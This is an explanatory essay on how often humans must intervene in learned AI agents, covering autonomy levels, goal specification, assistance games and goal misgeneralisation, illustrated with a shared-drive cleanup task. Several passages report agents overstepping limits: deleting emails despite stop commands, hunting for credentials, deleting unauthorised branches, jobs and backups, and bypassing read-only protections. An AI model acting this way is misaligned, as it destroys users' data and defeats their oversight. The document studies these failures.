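# Human-specified goals and how often humans must intervene in learned AI systems

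## What does it mean to direct a system at decision points?

An AI agent is software that acts on a person's behalf, for example by reading files, sending messages, running code or navigating web pages. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines agents as compound software systems that contain at least one AI model and act within some environment. Such agents are usually also learned systems, meaning that their behaviour comes from training on data or rewards rather than from hand-written rules.

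People can direct such a system in two main ways. Under continuous control, a person approves or steers every action. Under decision-point direction, a person states the system's purpose at the start, and the system then acts alone except at certain moments, called decision points, when it waits for a human choice. This requires far less human attention, but it assumes that what a person decides at a few moments governs what the system does in the long stretches between them. Continuous control hardly needs that assumption. If software follows written rules, an engineer can check the assumption by reading them. A learned system has no such rules to read, so checking the assumption takes theory and experiment.

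### One task, two arrangements

An office team whose cloud storage bill has grown too large might give an agent access to its shared drive and one instruction: cut the bill by removing files that nobody needs.

The purpose is the result the team wants, which is a lower bill with nothing useful lost. In the instruction, only the words "nobody needs" express the second half of that purpose. The options are the available actions, such as deleting exact duplicates, moving old video recordings to a cheaper class of storage, and clearing out the folders of finished projects. The completion criterion is the test for when the task is done and the agent must stop, for instance a monthly bill below $400. Without such a test the agent has no reason to stop, since a drive always holds another file that hardly anyone opens. Sensible decision points would come after the agent has inventoried the files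 but before it deletes anything, when it finds a folder whose owner has left the company, and before it empties the recycle bin, because nobody can recover the files after that.

Suppose the job takes 600 actions. Under continuous control, a team member accepts or refuses each one (list this folder, check when someone last opened that file, move this one to the bin). Under decision-point direction, the same person reads the inventory, picks duplicates and old recordings, answers a question about the departed colleague's folder and confirms emptying the bin, making about four choices instead of 600.

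Engineers and regulators usually describe such arrangements by the person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system observes, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, the system cannot complete the cycle without a person. In the strict sense, this applies to every action and is the same as continuous control. With a human on the loop, the system does not wait, but a person watches and can step in. In goal-setting alone, the person states the goal, starts the system and returns for the result. Decision-point direction puts a human in the loop at a few moments and does not specify whether anyone watches in between.

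Actual usage is looser than this. *AI in the Loop* (2022), an announcement from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, points out that practitioners who say "human in the loop" tend to mean a model that runs with minimal human influence and perhaps consults someone before a final decision. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) objects that some designs place a person in the loop only to approve a predetermined computation, and that these designs neither enable nor respect that person's own judgment. The label alone therefore doesn't establish how often the system waits for a person, or what that person can change when it does.

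The amount of human intervention in a single task can vary widely, as Herrmann (2026) shows in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* with a parking example from earlier work with Schmidt. The driver of a conventional car judges the situation and corrects the steering, throttle or brake every 100 to 500 milliseconds, or 60 to 300 times in a thirty-second manoeuvre. With automatic parking, the driver chooses the space and starts the process. With a driverless car, the driver walks away and the car finds its own space. Citing European Union guidelines, Herrmann notes that intervening in every decision cycle may be neither possible nor desirable. He adds that if people routinely have to step in, they would do better to replace or reconfigure the system. Stopping the automatic manoeuvre while a group of small children passes is an exception,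 after which the car resumes where it left off.

### Actions that last

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from numerical rewards, can describe exactly what it means to hand over a stretch of work. In its standard model, at each discrete time step *t*, the system perceives a state *s*, picks an action, and receives a reward and a new state. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Each action in the standard model lasts only one step, so the system cannot choose "archive the old recordings" as a single action.

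Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, supplied one. Their temporally extended action (they call it an "option", in a technical sense that also covers single-step actions) is a triple ⟨*I*, π, β⟩:

- *I* is the set of states in which the action may start.
- π is the policy that picks each step while the action runs.
- β gives, for every state, the probability that the action ends on arriving there.

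The action is available in any state that belongs to *I*. Once something selects it, π picks the first step and the environment moves to a new state. There the action either ends, with the probability β assigns to that state, or continues, with π picking the next step. When it ends, another action is selected. Their example is opening a door, which has a policy for reaching, grasping and turning the knob, a termination condition that is met when the door is open, and a starting set limited to states in which there is a door.

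"Archive the old recordings" has the same structure. The starting set contains the states in which the drive holds recordings more than three years old and the agent has permission to write to the archive. The policy walks the folders, checks dates, copies each old recording, verifies the copy and removes the original. The value of β is 1 when no old recordings remain or when a copy fails, and 0 otherwise.

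In the 1999 paper, the system uses a higher-level policy to select the next temporally extended action. In decision-point direction, a person selects it instead. Sutton and colleagues do not do this, but their formalism allows it without any change, and we can use it to calculate how decision-point direction compares with continuous control. If the termination probability β is the same in every state, an extended action lasts exactly *k* steps with probability (1 − β)^(*k*−1) · β, and its mean length is 1/β steps. This mean is one measure of the granularity of intervention, which is the number of system actions between one human decision and the next.

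For the 600-step storage task:

| β | Mean steps between human choices | Human choices in 600 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 600 |
| 0.1 | 10 | about 60 |
| 0.02 | 50 | about 12 |
| 0, until the task ends | 600 | 1 |

The top row is continuous control and the bottom row is goal-setting alone. Sutton and colleagues treat an ordinary single action as the special case in which β equals 1 in every state. Continuous control is thus the limiting case of direction at decision points, and the two differ in degree.

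With β at 0.02, a stretch lasts 50 steps on average, but about one in twenty runs past 150 steps, because 0.98 to the power of 150 is roughly 0.05. A designer would place decision points deliberately, setting β to 1 in exactly those states where the next step cannot be undone or where the agent lacks a fact that only a person has. Twelve decisions placed this way may protect a team better than sixty at trivial moments, so the number of human decisions is a poor measure of human control unless one also knows where they fall.

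A rule such as "check with me after every fifty deletions" needs more than the basic version, in which β depends only on the current state and so can't reflect how long an action has been running. Sutton and colleagues therefore also allow a semi-Markov version, which makes timeouts possible by letting both the policy and the ending depend on everything that has happened since the action began. They also show that interrupting an action before its own ending, when a better choice has appeared, can give better results than completing it. The human on the loop can interrupt in a similar way, but has to notice the better choice first.

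Two assumptions are more questionable than the arithmetic. The first is that actions have a lowest level, which somebody has to choose. Calling a taxi, the 1999 paper's example, can be one decision, a series of dialled digits, or a much longer series of muscle contractions. Similarly, an agent on the shared drive may write a one-line script that deletes 4,000 files. The script is logged as one action, so a person who approves every action approves 4,000 deletions with one click. This is continuous control if the unit is a command, but decision-point direction with very long gaps if the unit is a file.

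The other assumption is that one can inspect the policy π. Sutton and colleagues claim an advantage over earlier theory, which treated extended actions as black boxes, because their extended actions are policies that a designer can examine and change. A team member who picks "archive the old recordings" from an agent's list cannot do this, because they select only a description and a trained network supplies the policy. The mathematics gives the number of human choices for any policy, even one unrelated to the description.

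### From undersea vehicles to user roles

The practice of letting people make the choices while a machine does the work between them developed around machines that people could not reach. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how operators remotely control underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms, and how the operator's role changes with the degree of automation. Most other scales of automation derive from the ten-level scale that came out of this work. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, describe level 1 as the human doing everything without help from a computer, and level 2 as the computer offering a full set of alternatives. At level 5, the computer carries out its own suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person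 vetoes it within a limited time. At level 10, the computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

The scale measures who decides but not how much each decision covers. Level 5 describes both an agent that asks before every deletion and one that asks once before clearing out an entire archive.

Parasuraman and colleagues identify four classes of function that automation can take over: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the action out. A system can be highly automated for one of these and much less so for another. The storage agent might list every file and rank the unused ones without human involvement, leave the team to select which to delete, and then delete those without asking again. A single number for "how automated" the agent is would not show that people kept the one function they cared about. They also warn that automation changes human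 work as well as replacing it, and can impose new coordination demands on the operator. This concern was familiar by then, and the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes a growing class of jobs in which operators have very high responsibility and very little to do.

Scales of this kind have since spread to driving, where regulators and manufacturers use the SAE levels of driving automation, and from there to AI agents. Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to operate without user involvement, and grade it by the user's role. To show that autonomy is a design decision, they keep the model, tools, computer and request (a report on the economic effects of generative AI) the same and vary only that role. The table applies their five roles to the storage task.

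| Level | User's role | What happens on the shared drive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The person plans and does the clearing; the agent points out duplicates and acts only on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Person and agent edit one plan and divide the folders; the person can take over the agent's share at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and acts, and asks which projects still matter; the person answers and requests changes but may be unable to take over |
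| 4 | Approver | The agent decides what should go; it asks only when it is stuck or when an action needs consent |
| 5 | Observer | The agent finishes alone; the person can read the log and press an emergency off-switch |

Directing a system at decision points corresponds roughly to levels 3 and 4, and setting only its goals to level 5. Feng and colleagues say that an agent that must consult its user before each action has low autonomy, however capable it is. But the level alone does not determine β. They write that user and agent communicate most often at level 2, rather than at level 1, where the person does much of the work and calls on the agent only occasionally.

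They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can only call a calculator, but does so all day in the background without supervision, has high autonomy and low agency. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has high agency and low autonomy. The team with the storage bill can therefore limit what its agent can do at every level of the table, including the fifth, by withholding permission to delete.

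The method for measuring a finished agent's level is less settled. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which evaluators first run the agent on test tasks with no user. If it misses a threshold of success, they add approvals, then consultation, and so on down the levels until it passes. The least involvement it needs to pass determines its level. This seems to measure two things at once, since an agent may fail the unassisted round either because its developer made it wait for consent or because it lacks the skill to finish. Only a record of what the helper did can distinguish the two.

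Newer work has mostly adopted the levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting an organisation's own agents by risk, uses the five roles and calls for stricter governance as autonomy rises. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales, which shows how easily their terms can be confused. On one of them, "consultant" is the role of an AI that contributes only when a person calls on it, whereas on Feng and colleagues' scale it is the user's role and the agent leads.

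A more basic objection to scales of autonomy is that they grade the wrong parts of the process. A review by Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo collects the usual criticisms, which are that operators lose awareness of the situation, contexts change, and trust drifts. Manheim and Homewood trace most of these to the way the scales are built. The scales assume one loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and they grade the deciding and acting, while the failures arise in orienting, the person's understanding of what is going on. Someone who answers twelve questions about a shared drive may have little idea by the ninth what the drive now contains, but the level of autonomy and the number of decision points would be the same for someone who did know.

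### What people fix and what they check

Both β and the levels of autonomy describe what a person does while the system runs, not how much that person decided beforehand. Discussions of human control often conflate the two.

Saito, Godsoe and Tan (2026), in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, treat goal-specification granularity and approval of individual actions at run time as separate dimensions. Goal-specification granularity is how much of the operative decision-making a person fixes when configuring and launching a system, and they grade it on five levels, from a full list of steps to a bare objective. It matters legally because civilians in wartime lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, and whether a contribution counts as direct can depend on how concrete the operation was when they made it. Someone who lays a mine has decided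 at that moment what will set it off, whereas someone who tells a group of AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses in a military supplier's network, and then leaves, has decided far less, because the system picks the machines, methods and timing afterwards.

The storage task shows why the separation is needed. The team can tell the agent to delete every temporary file older than ninety days in one named folder, or just to cut the bill, and then go home. Both count as goal-setting alone, since the team makes one choice and checks nothing afterward, but the first instruction settles nearly everything and the second almost nothing. The team can also tell the agent to cut the bill and approve each deletion itself, which specifies little and checks a lot. Giving the narrow instruction and still approving each deletion would specify a lot and check a lot, but few teams would put up with the tedium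 for long.

Setting limits in advance and checking decisions as they arise can partly substitute for each other. Manheim and Homewood argue that control always requires either predefined limits or immediate human judgment about what to allow, and that where the limits are incomplete, humans must stay involved to some degree. Limits are sufficient on their own only if designers have formalised every relevant situation, as they do for a fuel-injector pump, which runs too fast for anyone to supervise. Relying on human judgment instead requires a person who understands what is happening and can respond in time, which approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as requests pile up, makes harder. The situations that arise on an office drive full of other people's files are much harder to formalise than those of a fuel pump, so a team that wants few decision points there is relying heavily on limits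 that it probably cannot state in full.

The two dimensions can also fail together. Saito and colleagues recount an incident from February 2026 involving an agent built on the OpenClaw framework. Its user asked it to review an inbox and suggest deletions, but to take no action by itself. The agent lost this restriction when it condensed its record of the conversation to save space. It then began deleting emails without confirmation and continued despite repeated commands to stop, until the user physically terminated the process. Saito and colleagues class the instruction as a bare goal, which seems right for the choice of emails. But the user had also placed a decision point before every deletion. That decision point existed only in the agent's instructions, so it was lost when the agent's record of them was condensed. A mail server that required the user's own click for each deletion would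 have preserved the decision point regardless of what the agent lost.

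## How much of a system's conduct can people fix in advance?

An instruction can specify every step of a job or only its result. Saito and colleagues divide this range into five levels of goal-specification granularity. Their examples are cyberattacks on a military fuel supply, but the same levels apply to instructions from the team with the storage bill.

| Level | What the person fixes | Instruction for the shared drive | What the agent still chooses |
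|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fully specified | Target, method and steps | "Move the 43 files on this list to the bin, in this order" | Nothing of substance |
| 2. Method-specified | Target and kind of method | "Delete exact duplicates in the 2021 projects folder" | How to detect duplicates and which copy to keep |
| 3. Target-specified | Target | "Halve the size of the 2021 projects folder" | Whether to delete, compress or archive, and which files |
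| 4. Scope-specified | A range of possible targets | "Free up space among the finished projects" | Which folders to work on, and how |
| 5. Goal-specified | Objective | "Cut the storage bill" | Targets, methods and steps |

The level describes what a person did when configuring and launching the agent. Anyone can determine it from the instruction and settings before the agent starts, and nothing the agent does later changes it. The same agent can run at level 1 one day and level 5 the next. Saito and colleagues therefore distinguish granularity from autonomy, which concerns how independently a system completes a task, and from meaningful human control, a standard for judging whether a system responds properly to human reasons.

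Saito and colleagues focus on the person's act because their legal question depends on how much someone had already decided at launch. Approvals at run time cannot change that. They may well prevent harm, but the agent has already chosen what to propose. Saito and colleagues expect such approvals to protect people less as systems get better at generating and framing the options.

The levels rank instructions but don't measure how far apart they are, and some instructions fall between two levels. A person can also disguise a bare goal as a detailed plan by spreading it over a chain of requests, so classifying instructions reliably requires tracing the whole chain. Even an honest instruction can look more complete than it is. "Delete exact duplicates" seems to settle the method, but two clients' folders may hold identical copies of a contract because each client needs one.

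### Counting the open choices

Some arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much an instruction leaves open. Suppose one part of the storage job takes 200 steps, with ten alternatives at each step. The agent could then carry out 10^200 different sequences of actions. Information theory measures such a range in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the possibilities. Picking out a single sequence takes

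log₂(10^200) = 200 × log₂(10) ≈ 664 bits.

A twenty-word English sentence carries about 100 bits, at the common estimate of one bit per letter. An instruction of 100 bits can distinguish at most 2^100 cases, or about 10^30. If the team might have wanted any of the sequences, it leaves at least 564 bits unspecified on average, or roughly 10^170 sequences.

The main obstacle is knowing in advance what the agent will find, not the length of the instruction. The team could close the whole gap with 200 digits, one for each step, but to choose the digit for step 140, it would have to know what the agent will find there. A team that knew its drive that well would have little need for an agent to sort it.

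The count also overstates how much people must specify, because many sequences serve the purpose equally well. Fifty duplicates can go into the bin in 50! (about 3 × 10^64) different orders, and nobody needs to specify the 214 bits that pick out one of them. More generally, if a fraction *f* of all sequences serves the purpose, an instruction needs only log₂(1/*f*) bits to exclude the others. If one sequence in a million were acceptable, 20 bits would be enough.

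However, nobody knows *f* for a real drive, and those 20 bits help only if someone can express the dividing line in a form the agent can apply. "Files that nobody needs" describes the line correctly, but the agent can't apply it without knowing what everyone needs.

Experiments can show which omissions from a task description matter. *LHAW* (2026), a method for testing agents on long tasks, starts from a complete description and removes information about the goal, constraints, inputs or context. Agents then attempt the shortened versions. An omission counts as outcome-critical if it makes them fail consistently, as divergent if their results vary, and as benign if they infer what is missing. The same omission may be benign for one agent and outcome-critical for another.

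### Subgoals that nobody stated

An agent told to "cut the storage bill" cannot do so in one step. It might first need a list of the largest folders, and before that it may need permission to read folders it cannot yet see. Each of these is a subgoal, an aim the system sets for itself on the way to the stated goal. People could specify every subgoal themselves, but that would bring the instruction back to level 1 and leave the agent nothing to plan.

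In larger systems, an agent may start subagents, which are AI agents with their own tasks. Saito and colleagues treat the subagents' goals as system-generated, since no person specified them. Each time an agent delegates a task, the effects of the person's instruction depend on more decisions made by the system.

Some subgoals are useful for almost any purpose. An agent trying to cut a storage bill would benefit from access to more folders, information about who uses them and spare computing capacity. The same things would help it prepare an audit or move the team to another provider. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence.

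In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Stuart Russell expects a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective to acquire physical and computational resources. He also expects it to defend itself against any attempt to interfere, because interference could leave the objective unmet.

This prediction concerns very capable machines, and acquiring resources also has drawbacks. An agent that spends an afternoon working on one folder has little to gain from more computing capacity, but it may gain a lot from one more password. In office work, we should therefore expect the milder forms of convergence, towards access and information. Agents with quite different purposes may then overreach in similar ways.

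Subgoals complicate the claim that a well-directed system acts "only" on human purposes. An agent pursues a final purpose for its own sake and a subgoal as a means to something else. If training has given the storage agent the goal that the team stated, its only final purpose might be to lower the team's bill. It might still adopt the subgoal of obtaining an administrator's password, which nobody on the team asked for. The claim would then be true of its final purposes but false of its subgoals.

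Approval of a purpose can reasonably be taken to cover its subgoals when the means affect nothing else that people care about, as ordering a cake implies ordering the flour. This reasoning fails for the password, because the team's stated purpose covered the bill and the files but did not mention other people's accounts. To rule out such cases, one would have to make the much stronger claim that the agent pursues only subgoals the team would accept if asked. Whether that is true depends on how the agent handles everything the instruction left out.

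### Russell's case against fixed objectives

In the usual approach to AI, which Russell calls the "standard model", people define an objective and the machine finds actions expected to achieve it. He traces the underlying idea of rationality to Aristotle, who held that we deliberate about means and take the end as given. The standard model works well in chess because the rules define winning completely. Russell argues that people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly outside such artificial settings, and that a more capable machine then makes matters worse because it pursues the flawed objective more effectively.

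Russell's example is software that selects social media content, typically to maximise clicks. The designers presumably wanted it to find what users like. Russell argues that it also learns to change users so that their clicks become more predictable, because this too increases clicks. He says only that this effect may contribute to polarisation.

Russell would solve this by giving a machine only one objective, to realise human preferences, rather than by writing longer objectives. He proposes that the machine should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and that human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them. He formalises this as an assistance game, in which a person and a machine share one payoff but, in the basic version, only the person knows what it is. The machine begins with a probability distribution over possible payoffs and updates it as the two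 interact.

Uncertainty changes what the machine does only if it can learn more. Suppose the storage agent thinks there is a 90% chance that nobody needs a certain folder. Deleting an unneeded folder is worth 1, deleting a needed one is worth −5, and leaving the folder alone is worth 0. If the agent can't find out more, deletion has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, so it deletes the folder. An agent with a fixed objective equal to that average would do the same. But if the first agent can ask a reliable colleague, at a loss of 0.1, it can delete the folder only if the colleague says nobody needs it. Asking then has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.8, which is better than deleting without asking.

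On this view, a decision point lets the system both get a person's consent and learn something about the purpose from their answer. People need not fix the whole purpose at configuration as long as the system keeps receiving information about it afterwards.

Russell acknowledges large gaps in the proposal. It does not yet settle how a machine should weigh several people's preferences against each other, which even a shared drive requires. Preferences also change, and a machine might have an incentive to make them easier to satisfy. The mathematical results also apply only to machines that actually solve an assistance game. Telling a language model to be uncertain about its user's wishes does not give it a well-founded probability distribution over them.

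### Incomplete contracts and the human comparison

Economists study a similar problem in contracts between people, where a principal wants work done and an agent does it. A complete contract would align the agent's conduct with the principal's aims in every possible state of the world.

Nobody writes a complete contract because it would have to cover too many situations. In the storage job, if each step can turn up just two different findings, a plan for every contingency over 200 steps needs 2^200 − 1 entries, or about 1.6 × 10^60. The 664 bits calculated earlier are enough to specify one sequence of actions, but a complete contract has to cover every sequence of findings that might call for different actions.

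*Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to large language models, the learned systems that most current AI agents run on. It treats the model as the agent and its developer or user as the principal. The contract pairs an action with a reward function, which scores each combination of prompt and response.

Such a contract remains incomplete because there are too many possible situations to list, and because human values are hard to translate into scores even for the situations listed. A term such as "no harmful bias" leaves open what counts as harmful or as bias, and both depend on context.

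The comparison with an employment contract is imperfect. Employees have their own interests, and much of contract theory concerns how to keep those interests from working against the employer. Russell points out that a machine in an assistance game has no such interests. Stanczak and colleagues also stretch the idea of accepting a contract by treating a model's failure to converge on the desired output as a rejection. But their argument that contracts must have gaps does not depend on this part of the analogy, because gaps arise from the number of situations and the vagueness of values, whatever the agent's motives.

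People cooperate under incomplete contracts because law, economic institutions and social norms fill many of the gaps. Stanczak and colleagues emphasise normative competence, the ability to judge what behaviour is appropriate in context. They give the example of a model that recommends a bar for the evening in a region where alcohol is prohibited. The recommendation meets the literal request, but a person familiar with the place would not have made it.

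Human delegation thus suggests that incomplete instructions don't make delegation to AI impossible. A manager who tells a new assistant to cut the storage bill is also giving a level 5 instruction. The assistant leaves the payroll records alone without a rule about payroll, asks before touching the director's folder, and does not borrow a colleague's password. The manager and assistant share so much background that a message of only a few bits can settle much of what the assistant should do.

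No employer gives complete instructions, so it would be odd to require them for an AI system. It is more useful to compare how reliably people and learned systems fill the gaps. Delegating to a person also relies on more than their common sense. The human assistant knows they can be held responsible afterwards, and usually works slowly enough for someone to notice a mistake before it affects the whole drive.

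Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how well language models guess requirements that people leave unstated. They assembled 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt in the main experiment stated ten of its task's requirements, and they checked how often the outputs met the stated requirements and how often they met the unstated ones.

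In 41.1% of cases, the models satisfied an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for requirements about format but only 22.9% for conditional requirements, such as warning about the weather when it matters. Managing a shared drive involves many conditional requirements. For example, a folder may be safe to delete unless the client is still disputing an invoice.

The guesses were also unstable. Performance on unstated requirements varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt as performance on stated ones, and large drops after a model update were almost twice as common for unstated requirements. Stating every requirement did not solve the problem, because performance fell by as much as 19% as prompts included more of them.

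Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, o3-mini and several Llama 3 models, which newer systems have since surpassed. Current models probably guess more requirements correctly and can follow longer lists. The instability may last longer, because whether a model meets an unstated requirement depends on its default behaviour, which developers can change with every update.

### When agents fill the gaps wrongly

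Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes cases adapted from the company's internal log of incidents involving AI agents. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a software project). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, picked those whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

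Another agent ran into a login error partway through a task. It searched configuration files and system settings for other credentials without asking for permission. When a different user said "cancel my job", the agent looked through the jobs on a computing cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else.

All three agents were working towards something a user had asked for, but each filled a different gap that a single question would have resolved. The request about branches did not make clear how much it covered, and the agent chose a broad reading with irreversible effects. The agent that met a login error had no way to continue, so it set itself the subgoal of finding access, which is useful for almost any goal. The request to cancel a job did not specify which job, and the agent assumed that a similar one was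 the right one.

Anthropic separates overeager behaviour from honest mistakes. An overeager agent understands the user's goal but takes initiative beyond what the user would approve. An agent making an honest mistake misjudges what its action will affect, for example by assuming that a shared resource is a test copy. The two can be hard to tell apart. Anthropic attributes a deletion of remote branches to overeagerness, but also to a misinterpreted instruction, which sounds much like a mistake. The guessed job could be either, depending on whether the agent knew it was guessing.

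Anthropic uses these cases to illustrate what its automated reviewer of risky actions should block. An incident log cannot show how often agents fill gaps wrongly, though, because it leaves out the jobs that went well. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this on harmless requests in *Overeager Coding Agents*. They counted an action as overeager if the user had not explicitly or implicitly authorised it and it either changed something or read sensitive data.

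One of their scenarios closely resembles the storage task. A user casually asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains two junk files, two project files and an old backup with the only copy of some production credentials. A cautious agent would remove the junk and ask about the rest. In their illustration, three of the four coding agents deleted the backup.

To test whether clearer instructions help, Qu and colleagues wrote two versions of each of 76 scenarios, which differed only in whether the prompt stated what the user had authorised. The coding agent Claude Code, running the model GLM-4.6, took an overeager action in 0.0% of runs when the prompt stated this and 17.1% when it did not. Leaving out the statement led to similar increases with two other models.

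The researchers hand-picked these scenarios and regard the result as an upper bound. In a larger benchmark that varied five features of the scenarios at once, including prompt style and the number of distracting files, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points. Stating the scope therefore seems to help, but how much depends heavily on the situation.

Qu and colleagues worry that a stated scope lets an agent match its actions against the text instead of inferring the boundary. That is a flaw in a test of inference, but it would be useful to a team with a shared drive. However, the team can state only the boundaries it has thought of, and few people would think to mention a forgotten backup of credentials when asking an agent to tidy a folder.

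Even a written boundary does not always hold. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, had three recent models continue real coding sessions and found little overreach on average. But when the sessions involved a read-only file, the models usually bypassed the protection. An explicit project rule against doing so ended this behaviour in two of the models, while the third, Kimi K3, still did it in some runs. The rule named the forbidden action, so the remaining violations were not due to an incomplete instruction.

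## Does training give a system the goal that people state?

Kimi K3's violations suggest that an explicit rule does not control a learned system the way a line of code controls a conventional program. Training determines how strongly an instruction affects what the system does, and may not have given the instruction the role people assume.

### A goal in a slot and a goal among the inputs

Route-planning software stores its goal as a destination that the driver types in. A search procedure then compares routes on a map to find the best one that ends there. The same search works for any destination. If the map is out of date, the driver may end up at a closed bridge, but the program won't start looking for routes to another town.

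A trained policy has no separate slot for the goal. It is a function π(*a* | *s*, *g*) that takes the situation *s* and the stated goal *g* together and gives a probability for each action *a*. Adjustable numbers called weights determine how much each part of the input affects those probabilities. The words "cut the storage bill" reach a large language model as text, along with file names, error messages and earlier conversation, and only the weights make those words matter more than the rest.

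The contrast is less sharp when the planner is learned. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans with a learned transition model, which predicts the results of actions, and a learned reward model, which scores them. If the reward model is systematically biased, improving the transition model can make the outcome worse, because the policy then plans more competently towards the wrong result. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a planner with an estimator that can reject unsuitable proposed targets, but its reliability depends on how well the agent's knowledge of what it can reach carries over to new situations.

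### Why several goals fit the same training record

In reinforcement learning, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely. In the simplest version, the adjustment is

θ ← θ + α · *G* · ∇ log π(*a* | *s*, *g*),

where θ stands for the weights, *G* is the total reward that followed the action, and α is a small step size. The last term gives the direction in which to change the weights to make that action more likely. The designer's intention enters this formula only through *G*. Two goals that call for the same actions in every training situation produce the same rewards, so the algorithm can't tell them apart.

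Suppose a network with two weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂, decides whether to delete a file by adding up two weighted signals. The first signal, multiplied by *w*₁, is 1 if the file fits the instruction and 0 otherwise. The second, multiplied by *w*₂, is 3 if the file is old and 0 otherwise. In training, all the files that fit the instruction are old and all the others are recent. The network should give the old files a score of 1 and the recent files a score of 0, and it does this perfectly with any weights for which *w*₁ + 3*w*₂ = 1.

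If both weights start at zero and training reduces the squared error step by step, each step changes a weight in proportion to its signal, and the weights end up at 0.1 and 0.3. An old file that the instruction does not cover then scores 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, so a network that deletes anything above 0.5 will delete it. A recent file that fits the instruction scores only 0.1 and stays. The network made no mistakes on the training examples by the end of training, so more examples of the same kind would not change its weights.

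Bayes' rule gives the general result. Let *D* be the training record, and let *R* and *R*′ be two goals that predict it equally well. Then

P(*R* | *D*) / P(*R*′ | *D*) = [P(*D* | *R*) / P(*D* | *R*′)] × [P(*R*) / P(*R*′)] = P(*R*) / P(*R*′).

The odds between the two goals stay the same as before training, however long the record is. Training therefore underdetermines the goal. The goal that best describes the finished system depends on inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its training algorithm to favour some solutions over others. In the file example, the bias favoured the stronger signal.

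Researchers use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes this from goal misspecification, in which the training objective fails to capture what people want. A system that exploits a badly specified objective, for example by gaming a test, scores well on that objective, while a system whose goal has misgeneralised scores poorly in the new situation on the reward used to train it.

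### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents cope with new levels. The player's character starts at the far left and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a single coin. Software generates the levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a few of them.

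Langosco and colleagues trained a neural network agent to play a video game from screen images, with a reward of 10 for collecting the coin and 0 for anything else. During training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. In the test, they moved it to a random spot that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout, but "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level.

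An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so a raw success rate can mislead. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. A baseline program that switched at random between moving right and jumping or dropping to the right got it in 55.50%. The small difference could come entirely from the trained agent's skill at staying alive.

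The agent might also have learned to head for the end wall rather than to go right. To find out, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. It reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. They then examined the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward. The part that chooses actions learns from these estimates. The critic gave its highest values to positions at the wall, and whether a coin was present made no discernible difference. The two parts had learned different wrong goals, so it is hard to attribute a single goal to the system.

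In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward did not favour colour over shape, so no one could have predicted this preference from the reward alone.

A subgoal can also become a goal in its own right. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. Opening a chest used up a key. When they reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys, although it could use only half of them. Similarly, if access to folders was always scarce in training, the storage agent might keep acquiring permissions after it had all it needed.

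Low reward can also result from incompetence, so Langosco and colleagues gave a formal test to distinguish it from goal misgeneralisation. They compare how probable the agent's path τ is under a mixture of goal-seeking policies, *p*_agt(τ), and under a mixture of policies without goals, *p*_dev(τ). Goal misgeneralisation occurs when test reward is low but *p*_agt(τ) is on average larger than *p*_dev(τ). In a small grid, the calculated probability of goal-seeking was 0.9999 for a policy that reliably went to the goal's old position, and 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and then got lost. The calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments, so it isn't a practical way to check an office agent.

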